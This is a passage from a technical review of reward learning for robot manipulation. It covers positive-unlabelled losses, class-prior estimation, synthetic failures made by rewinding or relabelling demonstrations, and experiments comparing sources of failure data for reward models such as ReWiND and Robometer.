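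People who know what matters are the most direct source of information about which features are irrelevant. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) finds that irrelevant features make a learned reward more likely to look right on its training data and then lead to bad behaviour. It suggests asking people to identify these features and removing them from the input.

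Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, let people correct a robot by rearranging the scene. In their test, a robot arm should avoid passing over a laptop, and a harmless cup stands next to it. Moving the arm away from the laptop also moves it away from the cup, and none of their four models could learn from such corrections that only the laptop mattered. When they kept the arm's path fixed and moved only the laptop, one model learned roughly the right rule. Two others marked too wide an area as dangerous, and the fourth model's input had too little information about the objects. The researchers generated all the corrections themselves, so how well this works with ordinary users is still unknown.

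## Successful episodes that are trained as failures

A reward model that attends only to the red cube can still learn from wrong labels. The basic loss pushes the predicted reward for every unlabelled state towards 0, including states from episodes in which the robot did the task. The worked example has none of these false negatives because it assumes that all 200 unlabelled episodes failed.

ORIL's stated proportions show how common successful episodes trained as failures can be. If a quarter of 8,000 episodes succeed and one in sixteen of those 2,000 successes is moved to the expert set, the loss treats 125 of them as successes and the other 1,875 as failures.

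Image augmentation does not change these labels. If the model trains on 81 shifted copies of an unlabelled lift, all 81 have a target of 0. Augmentation can still affect how much harm the wrong labels do, because much of that harm comes through memorisation.

### How wrong labels encourage memorisation

For simplicity, this calculation treats each episode as a single item. The loss averages over the expert set and the unlabelled data separately, so the weight of the 1,875 unlabelled successes depends on their share of the unlabelled data, which is 24%, rather than on how many there are compared with the 125 in the expert set. A model that recognises success but can't tell one successful episode from another minimises the loss by scoring every success 1/(1 + 0.24) = 0.81 and every failure 0. An agent could learn well from those scores.

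But this model's loss is 0.61, while a model that memorises the 125 demonstrations can get close to 0. If the unlabelled data held no successes, this model could also get close to 0, and memorising would lower the loss by almost nothing. In adversarial imitation, the agent adds more successes to the unlabelled data as it improves, so memorising lowers the loss by more and more.

Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured the damage directly. Their agents followed written instructions in BabyAI, a simple grid world. They trained GAIL as usual, then repeated the training after removing the agent's successful episodes from the discriminator's examples of failure. The true reward identified those episodes, but the agent never received it. These are the success rates with the smallest expert sets:

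| Method | Go to an object | Pick up an object | Put one object next to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 67.3% | 65.2% | 26.8% |
| GAIL | 52.3% | 60.4% | 26.9% |
| GAIL with successes removed | 99.5% | 98.2% | 66.7% |
| Their own method, no true reward | 98.9% | 96.5% | 98.2% |

This is strong evidence because the two GAIL rows differ only in which agent episodes count as failures. Ordinary GAIL reached 95% to 99% with 64 times as many demonstrations, so false negatives did the most harm when demonstrations were scarce. Even the smallest sets, though, held between about 2,000 and 5,500 demonstrations.

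One method pairs each agent episode with a randomly chosen wrong instruction. An agent that went to the yellow key has almost certainly failed at "go to the red ball", so the pair is a safe example of failure. A second discriminator learns to recognise finished episodes. The method requires several tasks to swap between, although a laboratory with only one could add others.

An older remedy works with a single task. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, rank the agent's states by the reward model's score and drop the highest-scoring ones before using the rest as failures. On a block-moving task, they got the best results by dropping the top 75%. When they kept more states, learning started faster but performance deteriorated after 100 to 200 million steps. Dropping too many can remove the most informative failures, so they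 recommend tuning the percentage for each task.

### Deriving the positive-unlabelled loss

*Positive-unlabelled learning* estimates how much the hidden successes add to the loss in total and subtracts that amount, without trying to identify them. Xu and Denil brought the idea to reward models in 2019, and ORIL's full method uses a version of it.

Suppose we did have a set of known failures, $D_F$. The natural loss would then be

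$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_E}\left[-\log R_\psi(s)\right]+(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_F}\left[-\log\left(1-R_\psi(s)\right)\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the *class prior*, the share of the unlabelled data that are successes. We can't compute the second term without labelled failures. But the unlabelled data are a mixture, with a share $\eta$ of successes and $1-\eta$ of failures. If the expert set is typical of those successes, then

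$$\mathbb{E}_{D_U}\left[-\log(1-R_\psi)\right]=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{D_E}\left[-\log(1-R_\psi)\right]+(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[-\log(1-R_\psi)\right]$$

Rearranging gives the missing term as the unlabelled term minus a share of the expert term, and putting that into the first formula gives

$$L_{\text{PU}}(\psi)=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{D_E}\left[-\log R_\psi\right]+\mathbb{E}_{D_U}\left[-\log(1-R_\psi)\right]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{D_E}\left[-\log(1-R_\psi)\right]$$

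The middle term still treats every unlabelled state as a failure. The last term uses expert states to estimate how much of that loss comes from successes, and subtracts it.

With unlimited data, the score that minimises this loss is $\eta\,p_E/p_U$, the probability that an unlabelled state comes from a successful episode. For the basic loss, it is $p_E/(p_E+p_U)$. Both rise with $p_E/p_U$, so they rank states in the same order. The correction therefore helps mainly when data are limited, because it lets a model that recognises success reach a loss of 0 without memorising anything.

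### Why deep networks need the non-negative version

A flexible network can exploit the correction. Suppose 25 of 100 unlabelled frames show a success, and $\eta$ is 0.25. One model scores every success 0.99 and every failure 0.01. Another has memorised the expert frames, so it scores those 0.99 and everything else 0.01.

For the first model, the middle term is 0.25 × 4.61 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 1.16. Subtracting 0.25 × 4.61 = 1.15 leaves 0.01. The memorising model classifies all the unlabelled frames as failures, so its middle term is only 0.01, but the same 1.15 is subtracted.

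| Model | Basic loss | Corrected loss | Non-negative loss | True loss on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises success | 1.17 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Memorises the expert frames | 0.02 | −1.14 | 0.00 | 1.16 |

The corrected loss favours the memorising model by 1.15, the same margin as the basic loss. Unlike the basic loss, it has no lower bound, because the amount it subtracts grows without limit as the scores of the expert frames approach 1.

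Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, start from the fact that the last two terms together estimate a loss on failures, which can't be negative. Their version stops that estimate at zero:

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{D_E}\left[-\log R_\psi\right]+\max\left\{0,\ \mathbb{E}_{D_U}\left[-\log(1-R_\psi)\right]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{D_E}\left[-\log(1-R_\psi)\right]\right\}$$

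The maximum alone leaves the two models in the table almost equal. When the estimate for a batch falls below zero, or below a small tolerance, the training algorithm also takes a step in the opposite direction, which raises the scores of unlabelled frames and lowers those of expert frames.

Kiryo and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits of both kinds. A network trained with the plain correction reached a negative training loss while its test loss rose. The non-negative version ended with the lowest test loss, lower even than that of a classifier trained on 100 labelled even digits and 50 labelled odd ones. A linear model didn't need the non-negative version. These results are encouraging for small expert sets, but 100 separate digits contain far more variety than 100 frames of one demonstration.

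### Xu and Denil's experiments

Xu and Denil tested the loss in adversarial imitation, where the unlabelled data are the agent's own episodes. In two tasks, a simulated arm had to lift a banana-shaped object or stack a red cube on a blue one, with other objects in the tray. In the third, a two-legged figure had to walk. The expert sets held 50 trajectories each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking, all from agents trained on the true reward. The discriminators received only camera images, while the policies received exact positions and other measurements, so that failures to learn a policy from pixels could not distort the comparison.

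The experiments compared an unregularised GAIL discriminator with one that had heavy augmentation and dropout, then added the correction with and without the non-negative limit. The augmentations were crops, horizontal flips, pixel noise, and changes of colour and contrast. Each result is the average of five runs.

On the lifting task, the unregularised discriminator overfitted from the start and the agent learned nothing. The agent did learn with augmentation and dropout, and adding the non-negative loss helped it learn faster and come close to the expert. On the stacking task, the augmented GAIL discriminator began to overfit at about 10 million steps, or 25,000 episodes. The version with the non-negative loss did much better on this task but fell short of the best possible performance.

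The discriminators' outputs explain the difference on lifting. The augmented GAIL discriminator classified fewer and fewer held-out expert episodes as successes, while the one with the non-negative loss continued to classify all of them, and the training demonstrations, as successes. Both rejected nearly all held-out failures, so the corrected discriminator was not simply accepting every episode.

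This experiment shows that regularisation was necessary on the lifting task and that the corrected loss helped further. It can't show how much augmentation contributed, because the unregularised version lacked both augmentation and dropout, and the study didn't test the corrected loss without augmentation. The walking task doesn't distinguish the methods, since every version came close to the expert, including the unregularised one.

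The improvement was also not permanent. The version of the paper published at the 2020 Conference on Robot Learning adds that performance on the arm tasks tends to level off and eventually decline even with the non-negative loss. Xu and Denil suspect that the constantly changing data are to blame, since Kiryo and colleagues had tested a fixed dataset. Stored robot data are fixed too, so this particular problem may be milder offline. (Anyone implementing the method should use the published version, because the first one swaps the expert and agent data in one formula.)

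ORIL provides a second comparison, on stored data. Adding the correction to augmentation and the split raised returns on all four of its arm tasks by 2 to 41 points out of 400. These gains were smaller than the gain from removing false negatives in BabyAI.

### Choosing the class prior

The loss requires a value for $\eta$, the share of successes in the unlabelled data, but the true share is unknown. Xu and Denil tuned $\eta$ for each task and chose 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. On lifting, the discriminator classed nearly everything as failure when $\eta$ was low and nearly everything as success when it was high. Only 0.5 led it to classify both held-out expert episodes and held-out failures correctly, and that value also produced the best policy.

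Much of this follows from the formula for the best score. A state that appears only in successes should score 1, but with the wrong $\eta$ it scores $\eta$ divided by the true share of successes, capped at 1. If half the data are successes and $\eta$ is 0.2, these states score 0.4 and count as failures. If $\eta$ is too high, the loss is computed as if the data contained more successes than they do, and failures that resemble successes get higher scores.

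No fixed $\eta$ can be right throughout adversarial imitation, because the agent's success rate changes. An agent might succeed in 10% of its recent episodes early on and 90% later. An $\eta$ of 0.5 is then five times too high at first, and by the end the loss pulls the score of an unmistakable success down to 0.56. In the lifting experiment, the discriminator classed more of the agent's frames as successes as the policy improved, and the share ended near 0.5. The loss itself pushes the share towards the chosen $\eta$, so this result is weak evidence for Xu and Denil's view that the share correctly estimates the class prior.

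Small errors in $\eta$ may not matter much. Kiryo and colleagues multiplied the true prior by factors from 0.8 to 1.2 on four datasets. Values that were too low generally did more harm than values that were too high, and on one set of photographs the highest value did best. They suggest that a slightly high prior counteracts overfitting. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* reports results that are insensitive to $\eta$, but it uses the corrected loss only to pick out unlabelled states that can safely be labelled failures. A second, ordinary classifier is then trained on those states, so errors in $\eta$ have a less direct effect. ORIL set $\eta$ to 0.5 on every task, whatever the share of successes, and left out the non-negative limit.

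du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2016), in *Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, show that $\eta$ can be estimated from positive and unlabelled examples under suitable conditions. *Alternate Estimation of a Classifier and the Class-Prior* (2018) updates the classifier and the estimate in turn. This works better from a good first guess, and the paper leaves deep networks to future work. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, report that classical estimators break down on high-dimensional data, which would include camera images. Their replacement method has guarantees if a model can cleanly separate even a small subset of the positives from the negatives.

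Suppose 40% of held-out expert episodes and 10% of unlabelled episodes score above some threshold, and no failure scores that high. Successes then make up 10/40 = 25% of the unlabelled data. The expert episodes must be held out because a memorising model might score all of its training demonstrations above the threshold but almost none of the unlabelled episodes, which would make the estimate close to 0.

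For a policy that is still learning, the estimated share of successful episodes would have to be updated continually. Xu and Denil propose this but don't try it, and tests of it in reward learning seem scarce. With stored data, somebody can watch a random sample of episodes and count the successes. If 25 of 100 episodes succeed, the estimate is 25%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

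Watching the sample also produces 75 labelled failures, which may be worth more than the estimate. Kiryo and colleagues cite a comparison of error bounds in which positive-unlabelled learning has the advantage over learning from labelled failures if

$$\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{n_E}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_U}}<\frac{1-\eta}{\sqrt{n_F}}$$

where $n_E$, $n_U$ and $n_F$ are the numbers of expert, unlabelled and labelled failed examples. Counting episodes as examples, with 5 demonstrations, 7,875 unlabelled episodes and $\eta$ of 0.25, the break-even point is about 37 labelled failures. With 125 demonstrations, it is about 500. The bounds assume a less flexible model than a deep network, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a laboratory with a handful of demonstrations should label some failures. Xu and Denil also give an untested formula that combines all three kinds of data.

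### When the demonstrations are not typical successes

The derivation assumed that expert episodes look like the successes in the unlabelled data. ORIL meets this condition because its demonstrations are a random sample of the stored successes, but a human operator's demonstrations may look different. Suppose the operator always grips the cube cleanly, while many of the robot's stored successes are clumsy lifts with one finger. No demonstration contains a clumsy lift, so $p_E$ is 0 for clumsy lifts and their best score under the corrected loss is still 0. A change in lighting or gripper colour between the demonstrations and the stored episodes breaks the assumption in the same way.

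The correction can help even then. Xu and Denil used cubes as the irrelevant blocks in the demonstrations and longer blocks in the agent's scene, so the shape of these blocks showed whether a frame came from the expert. The non-negative version still outperformed augmented GAIL on lifting. A discriminator that relied on block shape would reject every agent frame, which would push the estimated loss on failures below zero and trigger the reversed step.

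That step makes the discriminator accept some of the agent's frames, but the loss doesn't specify which. Xu and Denil say the choice "is left up to the inductive bias of the classifier", meaning the kinds of pattern it learns most readily. In the worked example, a model could accept a quarter of the unlabelled episodes because of where their blue cubes happened to be. Augmentation can influence which patterns the model learns, which is a good reason to use it with the correction.

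Sometimes the demonstrations contain mistakes. For this case, *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) reverses the roles, treating the demonstrations as the unlabelled mixture and the agent's data as the known class.

No correction removes the need for enough demonstrations. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) proves a worst-case lower bound on the number of positive examples that holds however many unlabelled ones there are. For an error tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, a learner may need at least

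$$\frac{1}{64\,\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{4\delta}$$

positives. With $\delta$ at 5%, this gives about 10 for a tolerance of 5 percentage points and about 63 for 2 points. These are independent examples, so frames from one episode don't count separately. A particular task may be easier than the worst case, but thousands more unlabelled episodes can't always make up for having only five demonstrations.

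The corrected loss may also penalise failures too little, as *Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2020) argues of both the plain and the non-negative versions. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) develops another non-negative loss for data in which positives are rare and hard to separate from negatives. Robot data often have both problems, because early policies seldom succeed and a near miss can look almost exactly like a success.

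### The same loss for scores that are too high

Xu and Denil also used the non-negative loss on reward models that overestimate unfamiliar states. These models learned from 50 or 200 trajectories with known true rewards. The trajectories were recorded at different stages of an agent's training, so they included both good and bad behaviour. The models' errors came from states outside these trajectories.

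The remedy adds a discriminator $D$ that estimates whether a state is familiar enough for the reward model's prediction $r$ to be reliable. The reward becomes

$$\hat r(s)=\begin{cases}r(s) & \text{if } D(s)>0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The states with known rewards are the positive examples, and the agent's own states are the unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. An ordinary discriminator would treat all the agent's states as unfamiliar, so it could learn to reject even those where the reward model is accurate.

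On lifting, agents trained with the non-negative version did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Every alternative did worse, including taking the lowest prediction from several reward models. On stacking, agents trained with the non-negative version reached the best possible performance, while those trained with an ordinary discriminator improved at first and then got worse. The prediction errors on lifting fit this explanation. The reward model alone gave scores that were too high, adding an ordinary discriminator made them too low, and the non-negative version with $\eta$ at 0.5 had the smallest errors.

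The filter also worked against the camera tricks described earlier, because the reward fell to 0 when the gripper left the view or the arm hid the objects. But it can only reject states that look unfamiliar. If a failure closely resembles the recorded successes, $D$ may accept it and pass on the reward model's mistake.

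## Failures and states that no expert episode shows

Distorted copies of expert frames never show a dropped cube, a peg jammed beside its hole or a tray with a new layout, so augmentation does not constrain the scores a reward model gives such states. Unlabelled episodes can supply some of these missing states, because many of them are failures, but a laboratory that has only demonstrations has no failures to train on.

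The easiest way to add examples of failure is to edit the demonstrations. Playing part of a successful lift backwards gives a *synthetic failure*, in which the robot seems to put the cube down again. Other edits change the instruction or cut the video short. Staging failures or recording the robot's own takes more work.

### Scoring progress instead of success

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, had about five demonstrations for each of 20 tasks in Meta-World, a simulated set of robot-arm tasks, and no recorded failures. Their reward model doesn't separate expert data from other data. It takes the camera frames so far, $o_{1:t}$, and a written instruction $z$, and predicts how far the task has progressed. For a demonstration of $T$ frames, the loss is

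$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(R_\psi(o_{1:t},z)-\frac{t}{T}\right)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_\psi(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t},z)^2$$

Frame 5 of a ten-frame demonstration has a target of 0.5. The frames marked "other" come from a video that doesn't match the instruction, and all have a target of 0.

These targets make a static cue much less useful. The blue cube in the worked example stays still for a whole episode, so a model that used only its position would have to give every frame the same score, while the targets climb from near 0 to 1. (A large enough network could still memorise the recordings frame by frame.) Elapsed time becomes a useful cue instead, because the training videos all have 16 frames and a model could fit the rising targets just by counting them. Zhang and colleagues warn that a transformer can "cheat" like this if every frame carries a marker of its position in the sequence, so they mark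 only the first frame.

Separate experiments support progress as a target. Lee and colleagues trained policies on three simulated tasks with several kinds of learned reward. Learned progress scores worked nearly as well as the simulator's true rewards, with little difference between continuous and five-level scores. A learned success-or-failure reward did significantly worse.

ReWiND also limits how much of the network can fit the demonstrations by training only a small four-layer transformer on top of two frozen, pretrained networks. DINOv2, a large image network, turns each frame into a list of features, and a language network does the same for the instruction. In early experiments, fine-tuning the pretrained networks sometimes hurt generalisation. But with them frozen, the reward model may never learn distinctions that their features miss. The model gave a low score to a successful demonstration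 of dish scrubbing, probably because the sponge was partly hidden and the outside training data contained no two-armed robots.

Four fifths of each training batch came from that outside data, which consists of about 356,000 trajectories in Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of robot recordings from many laboratories. "Five demonstrations per task" therefore describes only the data someone has to record for a new robot, and the reward model learns from far more.

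### Running a demonstration backwards

To make a synthetic failure, Zhang and colleagues cut a demonstration at a random frame $i$ and then play the previous $k$ frames in reverse:

$$o_1,\dots,o_i,\,o_{i-1},\dots,o_{i-k}\qquad\text{with targets}\qquad\frac{1}{T},\dots,\frac{i}{T},\,\frac{i-1}{T},\dots,\frac{i-k}{T}$$

Suppose a demonstration of the red-cube task has ten frames, the gripper closes on the cube at frame 5, and the cube is in the air from frame 6. With $i=8$ and $k=4$, the clip has 12 frames:

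| What the clip shows | Original frames | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper approaches and closes on the cube | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| The cube rises | 6, 7, 8 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 |
| The cube sinks back to the table | 7, 6, 5 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 |
| The gripper opens | 4 | 0.4 |

Each frame in the rewound clip keeps its original target. Frame 6 has a target of 0.6 both on the way up and on the way down, so a model that scored single frames would learn nothing new from the clip. Rewinding helps because the model takes in a sequence of frames. A model that only counted frames would predict 0.9 for the ninth frame of the clip, where the target is 0.7. Much of the benefit may therefore come from removing elapsed time as a spurious cue rather than from showing the model what failure looks like.

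During training, 80% of the videos are rewound. In a tenth of those, only the last three frames run backwards, to imitate attempts that nearly succeed. Zhang and colleagues picked these proportions in small early trials and did not tune them further. They acknowledge that some rewound clips are physically impossible, but argue that this does no harm because the model will never have to score such a sequence in use.

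### What happens without rewinding

Zhang and colleagues tested the reward model on 17 Meta-World tasks absent from its training data, such as closing a door when it had trained on opening one. They measured the rank correlation between score and time in successful demonstrations, which should be close to 1. They also took recordings of failures, near-successes and successes from agents in training, ranked the three groups by the model's average score on each task, and measured the rank correlation with the correct order.

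| Version | Training demonstrations | Demonstrations of new tasks | Order of failures, near-successes and successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| No rewinding | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| No outside robot data | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| No generated instructions | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| No demonstrations from the test environment | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Position marked on every frame | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

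Without rewinding, the model still orders the frames of its training demonstrations perfectly, so the training scores would not reveal that it does clearly worse on new tasks and much worse at telling failures from successes. Each task has only three groups to order, so swapping two neighbours lowers its correlation from 1 to 0.5. The fall in average correlation from 0.82 to 0.56 is therefore equivalent to about nine such swaps across the 17 tasks.

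Removing the outside robot data hurts scores on new demonstrations slightly more than removing rewinding does, but it barely affects how the model ranks failures and successes. This is what one would expect if the outside data teach the model about unfamiliar tasks and objects, while rewinding teaches it that progress can be lost.

It is unclear how much rewinding helps because it imitates failure. ReWiND also has a language model write several alternative wordings of each instruction, and removing those lowered the failure ordering almost as much, to 0.62, even though rewordings are not examples of failure. Marking every frame's position gave the best result on new demonstrations but a worse one on failures, which is consistent with a model that has learned to raise its score as time passes, whatever the robot does.

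The bottom of the table shows that, without the 100 demonstrations from the test environment, the model kept nearly all of its accuracy on successful demonstrations of new tasks but could hardly tell failures from successes. This matters for small laboratories because those 100 local recordings helped more with telling the two apart than hundreds of thousands from elsewhere.

### Policies trained on ReWiND's scores

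On eight new Meta-World tasks, agents trained with the reward model reached a typical success rate of 79% after 100,000 steps, against about 40% for agents trained with the best competing one. On a pair of cheap robot arms, an hour of practice per task raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%. With the competing model, average success rose only from 8% to 10%.

Besides the reward model's scores, Zhang and colleagues gave these agents a bonus for completing the task and ended the episode there. On the real robot, a person watching the arms signaled completion. In simulation the bonus was 200, while an episode lasted at most 128 steps with scores trained to lie between 0 and 1, so no failed episode should have earned as much as a success. That protects the agent from a reward model that scores near misses too highly. Agents trained with only the bonus had success rates close to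 zero. The experiments don't show what would happen if the reward model also had to decide when the task was done.

Every policy run used rewinding, so the evidence that rewinding leads to better policies is indirect and comes from the reward scores in the table.

### Old frames in a new order

Rewinding puts the expert's recorded frames in an order that no expert episode has, which is valuable to a model that evaluates sequences, but it adds no new states. In rewound clips of the red-cube task, the cube always returns to the spot where the gripper picked it up. It never rolls into a corner, lands on the blue cube or slips out of one side of the gripper. If all five demonstrations open the correct drawer, rewinding them cannot show the wrong drawer open. Like cropping, rewinding leaves the layout of the tray unchanged.

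Changing the instruction can produce some of the missing cases without any new images. For RoboReward, a general-purpose reward model that scores whole episodes from 1 to 5, Lee and colleagues keep a successful video and replace its instruction with one the robot did not carry out. A video of a robot lifting a red cube is a success for "lift the red cube" and a failure for "lift the blue cube". A model that gives both the same score must be ignoring the instruction or the cubes. They also cut successful videos short to create episodes with partial progress. The two edits produced 54,135 examples, and people checked those in the test set.

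Relabelling works best when the scene has more than one possible task. A tray with two cubes allows the swap above, but no successful video can be relabelled as a failed grasp of the red cube. A clipped video stops at a point the expert passed through on the way to success, so it may never show a peg resting on the rim of the hole, which a reward model for insertion has to recognise.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) mixes synthetic failures with real ones. Its dataset holds over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. Failures are hard to label with progress, because there is no obvious percentage to give a robot that grasps a cup, drops it and nudges it towards the plate. Robometer therefore learns from comparisons as well as from progress. It takes two clips and predicts which one does the task better, so a failed episode can be used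 without a progress score if it is paired with a successful one.

A rewound clip can also serve as the rejected clip in a preference pair. The preferred clip runs forward from one frame to a later one. The rejected clip either runs forward and then part of the way back, or plays the whole segment in reverse. A third kind of pair compares a video of the requested task with a video of another task. Liang and colleagues give both clips in a pair eight frames so the model can't use length as a sign of quality. Temporal cropping needs the same precaution.

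Robometer ordered trajectories correctly more often than earlier models and was 32% better, in relative terms, at separating successes from poor attempts. RoboReward's two models came first and fourth in a test of 22 models. These results are good evidence for the finished models but provide little evidence about the effect of synthetic failures, because the competing models also differ in size, training data and objectives.

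### Failures from four sources

If edited demonstrations leave gaps, a laboratory has to choose which real failures to collect. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) compared four sources of failure data on five tabletop tasks with a real robot arm. For each source, a separate small set of weights was added to the released Robometer model and fine-tuned. The policy was π0, a pretrained model that follows written instructions.

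| Source | How a failure arises | Episodes per task | Effect of adding more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinesthetic teaching | An operator guides the arm through a mistake, and the arm repeats it on camera | 5 | Not varied |
| Policy rollouts | π0 tries the task and sometimes fails | 5 to 20 | Best at 10; at 20, worse than no fine-tuning |
| Human video | A person makes the mistake by hand | 5 to 20 | Little change |
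| Simulation | Software alters a successful episode in a copy of the scene | 5 to 30 | Best at 10; at 25 to 30, worse than no fine-tuning |

Unlike rewinding, simulating failures produces new states, because the altered motion runs in a physics simulator. The software can keep the gripper from closing or make the robot release the object early, hit something on the way, or miss the goal by a small distance. It then counts how many of five milestones the robot reached in order and gives 0.2 for each. An episode enters the dataset only if two simulators agree on its score. Once someone has rebuilt the scene, generating these failures takes almost no extra effort.

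For the robot experiments, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues used each data source at its best size and trained policies on three tasks: taking a lid off a pot, pouring, and stacking cups. Average success was 40% with the original Robometer as the reward and between 60% and 73.3% with the fine-tuned versions. Kinesthetic teaching gave the highest success rate, but the sources that were easier to collect were close behind.

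Training on scores from the original, unadapted Robometer reward model reduced π0's success rate at stacking cups from 45% to 5%. Some of the cups were already stacked at the start, and Robometer gave the scene about half the maximum score before the robot had moved anything. In a failed pouring attempt that people rated 0.4, Robometer's score rose to 0.77 because the cup was moving in the right way.

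Much of the average improvement may come from repairing that one broken reward. If fine-tuning had only brought cup stacking back to 45%, the average would still have risen from 40% to 53%. Each average also covers only 60 trials, with a standard error of about 6 points, so the experiment can't reliably rank the four sources. Some of the gain could also come from successful demonstrations of these tasks, because the fine-tuned models trained on both successes and failures, while the original Robometer had neither.

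The finding that more than about ten easily collected failures per task can hurt has a similar complication. Training time grew in proportion to the number of episodes, so a model with 20 rollouts per task also trained twice as long as one with 10. Overtraining on a small dataset would produce the same pattern. Either way, adding every available failure could make a laboratory's reward model worse.

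With five simulated episodes per task, plain untextured scenes worked as well as detailed reconstructions. At ten, results improved with the detailed scenes but fell below the original model's with the plain ones. Given more plain-looking failures, the model may learn to associate the look of a simulator with failure, much as a discriminator can learn to rely on the colour of a gripper. The two versions also ran in different simulators, so appearance may not be the only reason.

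The study does not compare real failures with rewinding or with image distortions. Rewound clips stayed in the training mix for all four sources, and Robometer's pretraining had already included both rewound clips and real failures. The results therefore support only the claim that a handful of failures from the task at hand can improve a reward model already pretrained on both kinds of data.

### Offline scores and success on the robot

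Reinforcement learning on a real arm is slow, so most groups judge a reward model by its scores on stored episodes. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues tested this practice by comparing each reward model's offline results with the success of the policy it trained, for 15 combinations of reward model and task. People had given partial-credit ratings to the 250 attempts in the offline test set, which came from two policies that played no part in training. The correlation was 0.40 for ranking episodes and 0.24 for detecting success, and with only 15 points, neither is clearly different from zero.

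Lee and colleagues had found a much stronger link in simulation, a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out episodes and the success of policies trained on it. The two results can be reconciled because Lee and colleagues compared one model at several stages of its training, including its untrained starting point, so some of their rewards were very poor. Most of the rewards on the real robot were reasonable, and a correlation is harder to detect among models of similar quality. The only combination of reward model and task that did badly on both measures was the original Robometer on cup stacking. An offline test can apparently detect a broken reward but may not identify the best of several good ones.

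The model fine-tuned on simulated failures gave the failed pouring attempt scores close to the original Robometer's, which were too high. The policy trained with the fine-tuned model still poured successfully in 60% of trials, compared with 35% for the policy trained with the original Robometer.

### The case for recording real failures

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that reliable reward models need recordings of robots behaving badly, and that the field throws most of these away. They tested ReWiND, GVL and Robo-Dopamine on RoboArena, a benchmark where people at several sites rate robots' attempts. GVL asks a general vision-language model to estimate progress from video frames, and Robo-Dopamine is the predecessor of the model trained on edited images. For pairs of attempts at the same task, they counted how often each reward model gave the higher score to the attempt that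 people preferred.

On picking and placing, the models agreed with people 72% to 77% of the time. On tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, agreement fell to between 52% and 62%, where guessing would give 50%. When the models were wrong, they tended to score too high. In one recording from the group's own robot, the arms lift a lid as instructed but knock it into a bowl they were supposed to avoid, and all three models still give high scores. In another, nuts spill beside the plate while the scores from GVL and ReWiND keep rising.

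Tian and colleagues write that altered successes "cannot faithfully represent closed-loop failure modes", meaning failures that develop as a policy reacts to the results of its own earlier mistakes. For example, a successful episode doesn't show a lid striking the bowl, whether it is played forwards or backwards.

But ReWiND's poor result on RoboArena may be due as much to a lack of demonstrations from the test environment as to the weakness of rewinding. Tian and colleagues trained it on Open X-Embodiment, and in ReWiND's own ablation, it could barely tell failures from successes without demonstrations from the test environment.

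Their direct evidence for real failures comes from GVL, which can take examples in its prompt without retraining. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding videos of those failures raised agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks. On pouring and tool use, agreement rose by about 10%, but only when the videos came with a score for every moment. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found that failures in the prompt barely affected GVL, whichever source they came from. They gave each example one overall score and used an older language model, and either difference could explain the disagreement. In any case, showing a model failures in its prompt is different from training it on them, which did affect Robometer.

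One objection to collecting failures is that a reward model could estimate its own uncertainty and give low scores to unfamiliar inputs. Xu and Denil's familiarity filter worked roughly like this. Tian and colleagues reply that successes alone aren't enough to measure how often a model accepts a failure, since that rate depends on failures nobody has recorded. This seems right about measurement, but it doesn't show that a model needs failures in its training data, because a laboratory could keep a small set of them only for testing.

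### Learning from successes alone

*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from ReWiND's, gives the best evidence that reward models can be trained without failures. Its model trains only on successful recordings, with no synthetic failures or progress labels. From the last few frames and the instruction, the model predicts how the scene would change over the next half second if the task were going well. The reward comes from comparing this prediction with what happened.

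Both changes are differences between image features. Let $v$ be the predicted change and $u$ the actual one, and let $m$ be the shorter of their two lengths divided by the longer. The reward is

$$r=m\cos(u,v)-0.3\,(1-m)$$

where $\cos(u,v)$ is 1 if the changes point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. A robot that does exactly what the model predicts earns 1. One that moves in the right direction but only half as far earns 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. If it stalls, it earns about −0.3, and if it moves the right distance in the opposite direction, it earns −1. A dropped cube should therefore get a low score as it falls, even if the model has never encountered a dropped cube, because falling is not what a successful lift looks like.

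This avoids a weakness of progress scores. If a robot knocks a cup over right next to the plate, a progress model can give the image a high score because it may look like a late stage of the task, but the change that led to that image is still in the wrong direction.

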